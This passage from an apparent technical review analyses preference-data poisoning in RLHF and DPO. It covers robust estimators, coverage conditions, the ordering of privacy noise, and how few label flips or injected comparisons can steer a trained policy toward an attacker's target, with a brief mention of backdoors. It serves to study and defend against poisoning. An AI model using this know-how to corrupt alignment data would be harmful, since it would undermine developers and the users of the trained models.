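ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) log(HN/δ).

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The first term allows for the attacker, and the second is the usual allowance for limited data. The second shrinks as N grows, but the first does not depend on N, so the set never shrinks to a single answer.

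For each policy, the learner then finds the weights in the confidence set under which that policy does worst relative to a fixed reference policy, and it chooses the policy whose worst result is highest. It needs the reference because comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

Suppose the trimmed estimate puts answer A 1.0 above the reference and answer C 1.3 above it. Raters compared A with many other answers, so its plausible values run only from 0.8 to 1.2. They rarely compared C, so its plausible values run from −0.5 to 3. A learner that trusted its best estimate would choose C, but a pessimistic learner compares the lowest plausible values and chooses A. Pessimism is sensible here because an attacker can most easily inflate the scores of outputs that raters seldom saw, but it also makes the learner pass over C when C really is better.

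The allowance for the attacker can be large enough to make the method useless in practice. Suppose that every comparison involves a single step, there are 16 features, raters split 80–20 on every pair, and ε is 1%. The first term of ζ is then 0.24. A model that gives every label a probability of one half has an average log-likelihood only 0.19 below the best possible fit, so the confidence set includes the hypothesis that raters have no preferences at all. With that hypothesis in the set, no policy has a better worst case than the reference policy, so the learner can do no better than to keep it.

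Large language models often represent text with vectors of 4,096 numbers or more, and with that many features the same thing happens even when ε is 0.1%. The formula shows how the error grows with ε, but a developer could not use it as it stands to set the size of a confidence set for a chatbot.

### Three conditions on coverage

How fast the suboptimality gap grows with ε depends on what the honest comparisons cover. If every long answer in a dataset has bullet points and every short answer has none, the labels may show clearly that raters prefer long answers with bullet points, but not whether they like the length or the bullet points.

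Uniform coverage rules out such a dataset because it requires the honest pairs to differ by some minimum amount in every direction of the feature space, including the one where length changes but the use of bullet points doesn't. Mandal and colleagues call this minimum ξ. Under this condition, the gap is roughly proportional to ε/ξ.

We can read ε/ξ as the largest share of the relevant data that the attacker can corrupt. If houseplants have a feature of their own, and A and B differ by 1 along it, then ξ is at most 0.015, because only 1.5% of the comparisons involve that feature. The 46 flips are 0.46% of the whole dataset but 31% of the houseplant comparisons. The theorem requires ξ to be at least five times ε, so in this example it covers at most 30 flips, which would leave A ahead 90 to 60.

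A low relative condition number is a weaker requirement. The data need to vary only in directions that matter to the comparison policy, the good policy we measure the learned policy against. If the reference writes short answers without bullet points, the dataset above is good enough for a comparison policy that writes long answers with bullet points, but not for one that writes long answers without them. When ε is small, the gap under this condition grows roughly as ε^(1/4).

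Mandal and colleagues get a better result, a gap that grows as √ε, by also requiring a bounded generalized coverage ratio. This ratio depends on the average features of the comparison policy's trajectories, and it rises steeply when the data cover those features thinly. If the policy's average along some feature is 1 and the mean square of that feature in the data is 0.1, the feature adds 100 to the ratio. If the mean square is 0.01, it adds 10,000.

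| Coverage condition | What honest data must cover | Growth of the gap | Effect of cutting ε tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every direction in the feature space | Roughly ε | Gap up to 10 times smaller |
| Low relative condition number | Directions in which the comparison policy differs from the reference | ε^(1/4) | Gap 1.8 times smaller |
| Low relative condition number and bounded generalized coverage ratio | The same directions, and the comparison policy's average features | √ε | Gap 3.2 times smaller |

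Under uniform coverage, the bound shrinks more slowly than ε because it includes a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. Cutting ε tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, reduces the bound about sixfold. These rates assume a dataset large enough that ordinary sampling error no longer matters. One of the paper's bounds has a published correction, and the table uses the rates from the July 2026 version.

To halve the gap by checking data more carefully, a developer has to cut the corrupted fraction to roughly half its old value under uniform coverage, to a quarter if the gap grows as √ε, and to a sixteenth if it grows as ε^(1/4). In the last case, collecting honest comparisons on poorly covered topics may be cheaper than finding more bad records.

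The difference between ε^(1/4) and √ε comes mostly from how the learner searches for the worst plausible weights. The search depends on how the best achievable reward changes with the weights. For the slower ε^(1/4) rate, Mandal and colleagues use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that returns only an estimate of that reward, so the learner has to approximate the slope by comparing estimates at nearby weights.

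If each reading has an error of e, readings taken close together give a very inaccurate slope, and readings taken far apart miss bends in the curve. The best spacing leaves an error of about √e in the slope. The readings here already have an error of about √ε, so the final error is about ε^(1/4). To avoid this, a new algorithm also returns the average features of the best policy. For a linear reward, those averages are the slope itself, so the extra loss disappears.

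The two-worlds argument shows that no method can guarantee a loss below order ε. Nobody has shown that weaker coverage makes a loss of √ε unavoidable, and a better algorithm might still reach order ε, so we should not treat ε^(1/4) as a measure of the attacker's power.

### How far the guarantees reach

The guarantees apply to linear models, in which both the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another are linear in features that the learner knows in advance. The confidence-set methods depend on this linearity because linear rewards make the best achievable reward a convex function of the weights, so a learner moving downhill will not get stuck in a local minimum. A language model learns its features during training, so its reward is not linear in fixed features. Mandal and colleagues think that their method for uniform coverage could be extended to more general models,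 but they know of no similar results to build on when coverage is weaker.

The learner also needs an upper limit on ε. The guarantee no longer holds if this limit is too low, and if it is too high, the learner trims more honest labels than necessary and plans for more harm than the attacker can do. The data itself may not reveal the right value, since in the two-worlds argument a dataset with an ε-fraction of flipped labels looks just like a clean one. A developer would have to estimate ε another way, perhaps by having trusted raters relabel a random sample.

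The ε^(1/4) guarantee requires at least on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ comparisons. With single-step trajectories (H = 1), ten features (d = 10) and an ε of 1%, this comes to 100 billion, before constants and logarithms. The weakness of the bound for uniform coverage is a factor of e^(2L), where L limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector. If L is 3, this factor is about 400. It arises because the size of a score gap is hard to estimate from near-unanimous votes, since an 8-point gap and a 10-point gap both produce almost no dissent.

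Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple environment in which an agent moves between squares. They say that testing on the fine-tuning of large language models would be interesting but challenging. They also assume that the attacker can give a trajectory any features. This is generous to an attacker working with real text, so the bounds may be far too pessimistic in that setting.

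### Several agents

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the theory to several agents that share an environment, such as self-driving cars on the same road. Each comparison still contains two trajectories but now has one label for each agent, because what is good for one car may be bad for another. The attacker is the same as before, though the researchers call the model strong contamination. By altering a single record, the attacker can give false preferences for every agent.

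The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Nika and colleagues measure failure by adding up how much each agent could gain from such a change. With n agents and uniform coverage, this total is roughly proportional to nε.

When coverage is weaker, the data must still show the equilibrium and what happens when any one player deviates from it. Suppose two cars reach a junction, and in equilibrium the first goes while the second waits. To check that neither car would gain by changing, the learner also needs to know what happens if both wait or both go. It does not need to know what happens if the first waits while the second goes, because both cars would have to change. Nika and colleagues call this unilateral coverage, and under it they prove a bound that grows as n√ε.

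The multi-agent method estimates rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, as in the single-agent case. For every combination of policies, it takes a high estimate of what each agent could get by changing policy, subtracts a low estimate of what that agent gets by staying, and adds up the differences. It selects the combination with the smallest total. This keeps the attacker from making a bad combination look stable, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

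Nika and colleagues also consider a looser goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, to make the computation manageable. In this equilibrium, the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, and no agent expects to gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The researchers' algorithm for this goal keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

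### A limited number of flips in a stream of feedback

Unlike an offline learner, which cannot replace a bad dataset, an online learner collects new comparisons as its policy changes. This gives it a chance to recover, but also lets the attacker react. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that acts for K episodes and receives one comparison after each, between its latest trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. The attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total.

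Ni and Lai also change the learner's goal to improving the average reward in the worst α-fraction of trajectories, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of trajectories count five times as much as in an ordinary average, and the rest do not count. A false label about one of the worst trajectories can therefore do up to five times as much damage.

They measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over all K episodes. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the main terms of their bound are

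(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ measures how strongly the labels respond to small differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy labels, and the second is the cost of the attack.

Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode. The first part shrinks toward zero as K grows, while the second is proportional to C/K, the share of labels the attacker can flip. If that share stays at ε, the average loss stays at order ε, as in the offline setting with uniform coverage. If C is fixed, the loss per episode caused by the attack also shrinks toward zero. C might be fixed for an attacker with a limited number of fake accounts, but it grows with K for one who controls a steady fraction of all users.

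The defence limits how much any one label can change the estimated reward. A label has the most influence when its trajectory has unusual features, because few earlier comparisons balance it. The learner therefore gives such comparisons less weight. It computes u, a measure of how poorly the earlier data cover the new trajectory, and multiplies the comparison's weight by χ/u whenever u exceeds a chosen threshold χ. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the label cannot affect its own weight. By a suitable measure, each flip then moves the estimate by at most χ, and C flips move it by at most χC. The learner enlarges its confidence set by χC.

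This differs from trimming, which discards labels that seem improbable. The learners also differ, in that Mandal and colleagues' offline learner avoids options it has little data on, whereas Ni and Lai's learner tries them because they may be good and it can learn from the result.

Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with nine possible strategies, four final outcomes and 6,000 episodes. The attacker could flip 20 labels, and they tried four ways of choosing them. Average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that allowed for corruption but gave all comparisons equal weight had about twice as much, between 5,367 and 5,505. When the learner also had to discover how its actions affected the environment, regret was about 3,600 for the weighted version and about 6,000 for the equal-weight version.

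The experiments also included a learner that did not account for attacks, and in some runs it had lower regret than the robust learners. Its confidence set was smaller, so it spent less time trying barely plausible options. But when the attacker could flip 60 labels, the set contained the true reward throughout training in only eight of ten runs, and when the attacker could flip 80, it did so in none. The robust learners' sets contained the true reward in every run, but these learners had to be given an upper limit on the number of flips before training.

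## Corrupted labels alone, and the order of corruption and privacy noise

Many attackers can change labels but not outputs. A dishonest annotator, for instance, usually chooses between two answers that a model has already written. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study this weaker attacker, who inspects the whole dataset and can then change up to an ε-fraction of the labels to any value. They also consider labels that a developer flips at random to hide what any one rater chose, since a choice can reveal something private, such as the rater's appetite for financial risk.

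### One estimation problem for RLHF and DPO

Zhou and colleagues first reduce both training methods to the same statistical problem. For RLHF, they keep the linear reward of Mandal and colleagues, so an honest rater picks output A over output B with probability σ(θ · x), where x is the difference in features. Estimating θ from these choices is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers.

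For DPO, they assume a log-linear policy, which gives each output a probability proportional to e^(w · features) for some weights w. The normalizing terms cancel as before, so the score gap in the DPO loss becomes

β(w − w_ref) · x,

where w_ref holds the reference model's weights. This is logistic regression again, with θ = β(w − w_ref). The researchers therefore need only one bound on the error in θ, which they convert into a suboptimality gap for each method.

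### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let y be 1 if the honest label favours A and 0 if it favours B, and let Δ be the score gap θ · x. The usual loss for one comparison is then

−[ln(1 − σ(Δ)) + yΔ].

The label y appears in the loss only in the term yΔ, so random flips are easy to correct. If each label is randomly flipped with probability p, the recorded label z equals p + (1 − 2p)y on average, so (z − p)/(1 − 2p) equals y on average. Replacing y with this corrected label gives a loss that equals the clean loss on average.

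With p = 0.27, each recorded vote for A adds 1.58 to A's corrected total, and each recorded vote for B subtracts 0.58 from it. Suppose 80 of 100 honest raters prefer A. After the flips, about 64 recorded votes are for A and 36 are for B, and the corrected total for A is again about 80.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, had already reached the same loss by another route. If L is the DPO loss, their robust DPO minimises

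[(1 − p) · L(recorded label) − p · L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2p).

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed-label term instead of subtracting it, which weakens the preference a second time. If p is 0.2, the flips reduce an 80% preference for A to 68%, and conservative DPO would learn 61%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, as good as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. When trained on the flipped labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The researchers had first removed pairs with similar sentiment scores, so every flip was a clear mistake.

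Robust DPO's corrected loss can fall without limit when each pair has only one label, as in most real datasets. The loss counts that label as more than one vote, so a flexible enough model can keep lowering it by making its scores ever more extreme. Repeated votes on the same pair would hide this weakness. The theory avoids it by capping the size of the model's weights. In practice, a developer would have to stop training early or limit the scores in some other way.

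The two papers prove error bounds that shrink at different rates as the number of comparisons, N, grows. In the general case, the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues includes a term that shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of N^(−1/2) for the same loss, so four times as much data is enough to halve their bound.

The improvement comes from the proof. Both papers add a small constant to the measured variation along every feature, so that features absent from the data do not make the error infinite. This constant causes an error equal to its square root. The earlier proof required the constant to shrink no faster than about 1/√N, while the later one allows it to shrink at nearly 1/N. Chowdhury and colleagues had already proved the faster rate for datasets whose pairs differ along every feature direction.

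A special loss may not be necessary. The developer can instead fit the probability of the label after a possible flip, as UDPO does. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that this loss reaches a nearly optimal rate when the flips are random and the developer knows how often they occur, even though it does not match the clean loss on average, as Chowdhury and colleagues objected.

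### What more data can and cannot fix

Each corrected label is still either too high or too low. With p = 0.27, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.96, but they mostly cancel, so their average is typically about 0.01 over 10,000 labels and 0.001 over a million. An attacker's errors need not cancel, and changing 1% of the labels from A to B lowers the average by 0.01 in a dataset of any size.

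How much the false labels change the learned weights depends on where the attacker puts them. Under uniform coverage, where honest pairs differ by at least ξ in every feature direction, Zhou and colleagues show that the attack adds an error of order ε/(γξ). Without that condition, the error is of order √ε/γ. They measure this second error by how much it changes the scores of typical pairs in the dataset, so a mistake about a rare feature counts for less.

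The square root arises because the attacker can concentrate on one topic. If a share s of the comparisons involves that topic, and the attacker makes all their changes there, the votes on it shift by ε/s. Weighting this shift by √s, to account for the size of the group, gives ε/√s. This is largest, at √ε, when s equals ε and the attacker controls every label on the topic. For the 1.5% of comparisons about houseplants, √ε is 0.12, eight times as large as ε.

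The other quantity, γ, measures how much the votes respond to a small change in the score gap. If B is the largest gap that the theory allows, then

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

This is the slope of the sigmoid at a gap of B, where the curve is flattest. When raters nearly all agree, a few false labels look like a large change in the score. The table shows what happens when many raters judge one pair and an attacker flips 1% of all votes from the better output to the worse one.

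| Score gap B | Honest votes for the better output | 1/γ | Fall in the gap after 1% of votes are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150.4 | 0.92 |

With B = 5 and ε = 1%, √ε/γ is about 15. Two sets of weights within the allowed range cannot differ by more than 10, so the bound is useless. With B = 1 and the same ε, √ε/γ is about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues note that nearly all theoretical results on RLHF have a factor like 1/γ, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

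Their √ε improves on the ε^(1/4) that Mandal and colleagues proved under a similar coverage condition, but they acknowledge that their problem is easier because their attacker cannot alter outputs and they treat each answer as a single choice instead of a series of steps. They also need no trimming or outlier filter to estimate the weights, because a false label can only switch y between 0 and 1, whereas an altered output can have extreme features.

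### Noise before or after the attack

Zhou and colleagues add privacy noise by randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 that lets people answer sensitive questions with deniability. A randomiser keeps each label with probability e^ρ/(1 + e^ρ) and otherwise reverses it. At ρ = 1, it keeps the label with probability 0.73, so someone who chose A is only e (about 2.7) times as likely to be recorded as choosing A as someone who chose B. This guarantee is called local differential privacy because the label is randomised before the developer receives it.

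The developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it as above. The correction multiplies each recorded label by

c = 1/(1 − 2p) = (e^ρ + 1)/(e^ρ − 1),

which is 2.16 at ρ = 1. Whether this helps an attacker depends on when they act.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 raters prefer A, and an attacker changes 100 labels from A to B. If the attack comes before the privacy noise, the noise randomly flips some of the false labels, just as it flips some of the honest ones. The developer's correction accounts for flips in both groups and gives an estimate of about 5,900 votes for A. If the attack comes after the noise, none of the false labels are flipped, but the correction still multiplies their effect. The estimate falls to about 5,784, as if the attacker had changed 216 honest votes before the noise was added.

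In both of Zhou and colleagues' bounds, corrupting labels after the privacy noise is added, rather than before, multiplies the corruption term by c. This factor grows as privacy gets stronger, from about 4 at ρ = 0.5 to 20 at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, an attacker who controls 1% of the recorded labels can shift the estimated vote as much as one who changes 20% of the honest labels.

Someone who edits the developer's database corrupts labels after the noise step. So does a rater who bypasses the randomiser on their own device and submits a chosen label directly. A rater who lies but leaves the randomiser running corrupts the label before that step. Developers who use local privacy therefore have a strong reason to check that raters' software adds the noise.

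Developers could instead collect the true labels and protect privacy during training. In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that the errors from privacy and corruption then add up, with no multiplication by c. But raters would have to trust the developer with their real answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of order on GPT-2 Large. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 comparisons about personal finance, each with a low-risk answer marked as preferred. The researchers trained with robust DPO, and Llama 3 70B judged the results against the starting model. With 10% corruption, the average win rates over five runs were:

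| Privacy parameter ρ | Corruption before noise | Corruption after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The gap at ρ = 1 could easily be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was about five points. The gap at ρ = 0.5 is more convincing. But the simulated attacker chose labels at random, so the experiment mainly compares different numbers of wrong labels. At ρ = 0.5, the expected share of wrong labels was 40% when corruption came before the privacy noise and 44% when it came after.

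A separate test without corruption makes these win rates harder to interpret. At ρ = 0.1, the randomiser reverses 47.5% of the labels. According to the theory, the roughly 1,440 training labels then carry about as much information as four clean ones. Robust DPO still won 59.0% of the time and ordinary DPO 55.4%, so something other than the information in the labels probably contributed to these wins.

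Later papers prove smaller upper bounds on the error that corruption causes. The bound for Square χPO, a training method from the paper of that name, has a corruption term of √ε when the attack comes before the privacy noise and √(cε) when it comes after. Weng and colleagues improve these terms to ε and cε for the same method and prove results for online training.

These improvements assume a weaker attacker. Both papers use Huber's model, in which the attacker cannot concentrate all the false labels on one topic, such as houseplants. The better rate therefore does not replace √ε for an attacker who inspects the data and chooses which labels to corrupt.

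### Coverage of one policy or of all

An error in the weights does more harm if it affects outputs the policy often produces. Zhou and colleagues show that pessimistic RLHF only needs the data to cover the comparison policy, whereas DPO needs the data to cover every policy in the class it chooses from.

As in the earlier example, a pessimistic learner prefers the well-tested answer A to answer C, whose higher estimate rests on only a few comparisons, so false labels that inflate C's estimate do no harm. DPO does not track how uncertain a score is, so it moves the policy toward C. A guarantee for DPO must therefore assume good coverage everywhere the policy might go. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this requirement.

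The difference comes from pessimism, which a separate reward model does not provide by itself. RLHF that maximises the estimated reward without allowing for uncertainty can make the same mistake as DPO. Conversely, a variant of DPO called χPO adds some caution by changing how scores relate to probabilities. If u is the policy's probability for an output divided by the reference model's, DPO treats the score as β log u plus a constant that depends on the prompt, and χPO replaces β log u with β(u + log u).

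This makes large increases in probability much harder. Suppose β is 0.5 and a few bad labels give a rare output a lead of 5 points over the usual answer. DPO multiplies the rare output's odds relative to the usual answer by about 22,000. If the reference model produced it once for every 10,000 usual answers, it would appear about twice as often as the usual answer after training. Under χPO, if the usual answer keeps its old probability, the rare output becomes only about nine times as likely as before and remains below 0.1%.

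Square χPO keeps this change and also replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Without privacy noise, one label can then add at most 1 to the loss. The guarantee also covers policies that are not log-linear, which matters for neural networks.

### The disputed proof

Zhou and colleagues argue that Mandal and colleagues' proof for uniform coverage contains an error, and that the bound should include 1/γ. The proof has to show that the fit to the labels worsens quickly as the estimated weights move away from the true ones. How quickly depends on the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1/4 at a score gap of zero and smaller everywhere else. According to Zhou and colleagues, the proof used 1/4 as the smallest possible slope when it is the largest, and they are right that this reverses the inequality.

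In the July 2026 version of their paper, Mandal and colleagues use e^(−2L)/4 as the smallest slope, where L is again the limit on feature length. This corrects the direction of the inequality and produces the factor e^(2L) in their bound. Zhou and colleagues had asked for this kind of correction, which leaves the growth with ε unchanged.

The repair still seems incomplete. The new step assumes that no score gap exceeds L, which holds if the weights have length at most 1. But the algorithm allows weights as long as √(Hd), where H is the number of steps and d the number of features per step. With one step, 16 features and L = 1, the weights could have length 4 and a score gap could reach 4. The smallest slope would then be about 1/57, whereas the proof uses about 1/30. Limiting the weights further or using a larger exponential factor could fix this. The summary table near the start of the paper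 also still omits the factor.

### Corruption, overoptimization and verbosity together

A policy can score well and answer badly because the labels are false, because it exploits mistakes in the reward model (overoptimization), or because it has learned that longer answers are preferred. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) address all three problems in one objective. They prove that its RLHF version and its DPO version, DPO-COV, are equivalent.

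For corruption, they add an adjustable noise term to the score gap of every comparison and charge a penalty of λ for each unit of noise. The model can then explain a surprising label as noise instead of changing its scores. Solving for the best noise terms shows that, when λ is below 1, this simply caps each label's weight in the update at λ. The losses in this section differ greatly in how they treat a label that contradicts a score gap of 5:

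| Loss | Weight of the contradicting label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO, p = 0.2 | 1.33 |
| Likelihood allowing for flips, p = 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Squared error, as in Square χPO | 0.01 |
| DPO-COV, λ = 0.3 | 0.30 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model because it relies on honest labels elsewhere to balance them. This is reasonable when labels are flipped at random but risky when an attacker chooses which ones to flip. Losses that give contradicting labels almost no weight are safer if the model already ranks the responses correctly. But if an attacker has corrupted most of the labels on a topic, these losses may give almost no weight to the honest labels instead.

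Chen and colleagues prove error rates that match the best known rates for clean data. No method can achieve such rates against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels, because the two-worlds argument shows that a loss of order ε is unavoidable. The result can therefore apply only when the total noise is small relative to the dataset.

To limit overoptimization, the objective favours reward models under which no policy looks much better than a baseline. In the DPO version, an extra term does this by rewarding the policy for giving high probability to the baseline's outputs. If the baseline represents the dataset, the term keeps the policy close to answers that raters have seen.

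The verbosity penalty subtracts ω points per token from the reward when the policy is trained, but not when the reward is fitted to the labels. In the DPO version, an answer's score is its usual log-ratio plus ω times its length. If ω is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, length accounts for one point of the gap between their scores, so the policy learns less from that choice. The per-token penalty is the same for every prompt, so it also discourages long answers where raters preferred them for good reason.

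## The fewest label flips that move a DPO policy to a target

The guarantees described so far bound the damage that a given number of false labels can do. An attacker with a target policy, such as one that recommends a particular brand of plant food, instead wants to reach it by flipping as few labels as possible. Yang and colleagues study this problem for DPO with a log-linear policy, assuming the attacker knows the dataset, the features and the training method.

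### What a single flip does

DPO training settles where the gradient of its loss is zero, which means that the pushes from all the comparisons cancel out. For one comparison, let v be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one, and let Δ be the score gap between them under the current policy. The comparison contributes −βσ(−Δ)v to the gradient. If an attacker flips its label, it contributes βσ(Δ)v instead. The change is

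βσ(Δ)v + βσ(−Δ)v = βv,

because σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) always add up to 1.

The size of the change does not depend on Δ, so it is the same whatever the policy has learned. When Δ is 2, a flip replaces a push of 0.12 with an opposing push of 0.88, and when Δ is 5, it replaces 0.007 with 0.993, so the change totals 1 in both cases. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts.

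Let g be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over the dataset, at the target policy's weights. The attack hits the target exactly if

g + β Σ vᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over the flipped comparisons. The version of DPO that Yang and colleagues analyse also includes a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w_ref‖², for moving the policy's weights w away from the reference model's. With this penalty the loss has a single minimum, so training ends at the target if the gradient there is zero.

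Suppose the whole dataset is the hundred votes on basil, 88 for A and 12 for B. A and B differ by 1 along a single feature, and we ignore the penalty. The attacker wants the model to score A and B equally. When the scores are equal, each vote pushes with a strength of one half, so the 88 votes for A outweigh the 12 for B by 38. Each flip reduces that difference by 1, so the attacker needs 38 flips, which leave the vote tied 50–50.

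### A lower bound on the number of flips

The theory scales features so that no output's feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two of them is then at most 2 long, and one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. To cancel a gradient of length ‖g‖, the attacker needs

flips ≥ ‖g‖/(2β).

If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. An attacker who tolerates a leftover gradient of length t needs at least (‖g‖ − t)/(2β) flips. In the basil example, ‖g‖ is 38β, so the bound is 19 flips. This is half the true number because A and B differ by only 1.

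Lowering β usually shrinks g too, because each comparison's contribution to g contains a factor of β. A small β therefore may not protect the model, although Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β may require more flips to cancel a fixed g. Making the model score A and B equally takes 38 flips at any β.

Copying the dataset does raise the bound. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so if a developer includes every comparison ten times, g becomes ten times as long, again ignoring the penalty. In the example above, ‖g‖ rises from 20 to 200 and the minimum rises from 100 flips to 1,000. The dataset is also ten times larger, so the minimum fraction of flipped labels stays the same. An attacker who wants to move the whole policy to a target is therefore limited by the fraction of labels they can flip, rather than the number. Backdoors may be different, because there is evidence that a fixed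 number of poisoned records can create one in datasets of very different sizes.

The bound is only reached if every flip pushes in exactly the right direction, and flips that point in different directions partly waste each other's effort. Let B be the longest shift that any single flip causes, and let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two flips' shifts. Yang and colleagues prove that K flips cannot succeed if

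(‖g‖ − t)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With ‖g‖ = 20, B = 0.2 and no tolerance, μ is 1 if all the shifts are parallel, and the attacker again needs at least 100 flips. If μ is 0.1, they need at least 312. This test is fragile because μ depends on the two most similar comparisons in the dataset. A single duplicated comparison raises μ to 1 and removes most of the test's advantage over the simple bound. A second test in the same paper uses the largest overall push that the dataset can supply in any one direction, so one duplicate barely affects it.

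### Which targets an attacker can reach

An attacker can only flip labels on comparisons already in the dataset, and each flip pushes the policy away from that comparison's current label. If raters always chose an output with bullet points over one without, flips can weaken the policy's preference for bullet points but never strengthen it. If no pair of outputs differs in some feature, flips cannot change the policy's weight on that feature. Most pairs differ in many features, so a flip that moves one weight toward the target also disturbs others, and the attacker needs more flips to correct them. A target close to the clean policy usually needs a smaller total push, but even a nearby target can be impossible to reach with flips.

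A label also can't be partly flipped, so a dataset has only finitely many possible outcomes. A hundred votes on one pair can produce 101 splits. Fifty different comparisons allow about 10¹⁵ sets of flips, and the attacker has to find one whose shifts add up to −g. This resembles choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

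This is little reassurance to developers, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical ones, and the attacker may only need to get close to the target. If the gradient remaining at the target has length t, and the loss has curvature of at least m in every direction, the trained weights end up within t/m of the target.

Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. In one test they picked seven of 50 comparisons at random, calculated the total shift that flipping them would cause, and gave only that total to the search. It found all seven. The attacked policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as the policies in the SHP tests were from their targets. However, the researchers had built the problem so that a solution existed, and seven flips were 14% of the labels. The test shows that an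 attacker with full knowledge can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not how many flips a goal like promoting a brand would take.

When the policy is a neural network that learns its own features, a flip still changes the loss gradient by exactly β times the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, but that difference changes during training. The attacker can still choose flips that make the loss gradient zero at the target. However, the loss may have other stationary points, and training may end at one of them instead.

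### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Adding a comparison does less than flipping one. In the basil example, either 38 flips or 76 new votes for B would tie the vote. Raising B's share to 88% takes 76 flips or 633 new votes. At that target the policy already favours B strongly, so each new vote for B pushes with a strength of only 0.12, while a flip still has a strength of 1.

Nika and colleagues calculate how many injected comparisons an attacker needs, beginning with one who writes the entire dataset. Let ω be the reward weights that make the target policy optimal, and suppose the reward-model fit includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖². For RLHF with a KL penalty, the attacker then needs at most

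λ‖ω‖²/0.278

comparisons, rounded up. With λ = 1 and weights of length 10, that is 360.

The constant 0.278 is the largest value of s/(1 + eˢ), reached at s ≈ 1.28, where s is the score gap that the target assigns to an injected pair. A pair with a much smaller gap gives the model little to learn from, and one with a much larger gap has little effect because a model at the target already assigns its label a high probability.

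An attacker needs about λD²/0.278 label flips to move a DPO policy to a target, where D is the distance between the target policy's weights and the reference model's. When there are no honest data, Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this number, except for an allowance for how closely the attacker must hit the target.

Honest data make the bounds much looser. If each answer is a single step and ω has length 1, the upper bound for RLHF is about seven injected comparisons for every honest one, though far fewer might be enough. The lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of honest comparisons, since these might already support the target. With λ = 1 and 10,000 honest comparisons, it rules out nothing until D is about 53. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that real targets often lie far from the reference.

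Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker must add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. But only the upper bounds grow this way, and they don't rule out a successful attack with fewer comparisons. A simpler argument does support the claim. If injected outputs obey the same limit on feature length, each added comparison changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) additions, the same minimum as for flips. When the honest data oppose the target, ‖g‖ grows with the dataset, and so does this minimum.

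Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists attack better than RLHF, and that its advantage grows as the target moves away from the reference model. This conclusion depends heavily on the relative strength of the two penalties. With single-step answers and the same features for both methods, the required reward weights are β times the change in policy weights, so ‖ω‖ = βD. If β is 0.1 and D is 100, RLHF needs at most 360 injected comparisons and DPO about 36,000. But the same λ penalises a given change in the policy 1/β² times as heavily in DPO, or 100 times here. If DPO used a λ of 0.01, the two methods would solve the same regression problem and need the same number of comparisons. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty, so the result is weak evidence that DPO is safer in practice.

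### The same effect with fewer flips

Many attacks flip more labels than necessary. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) take an existing attack and look for a smaller set of flips that produces the same reward model.

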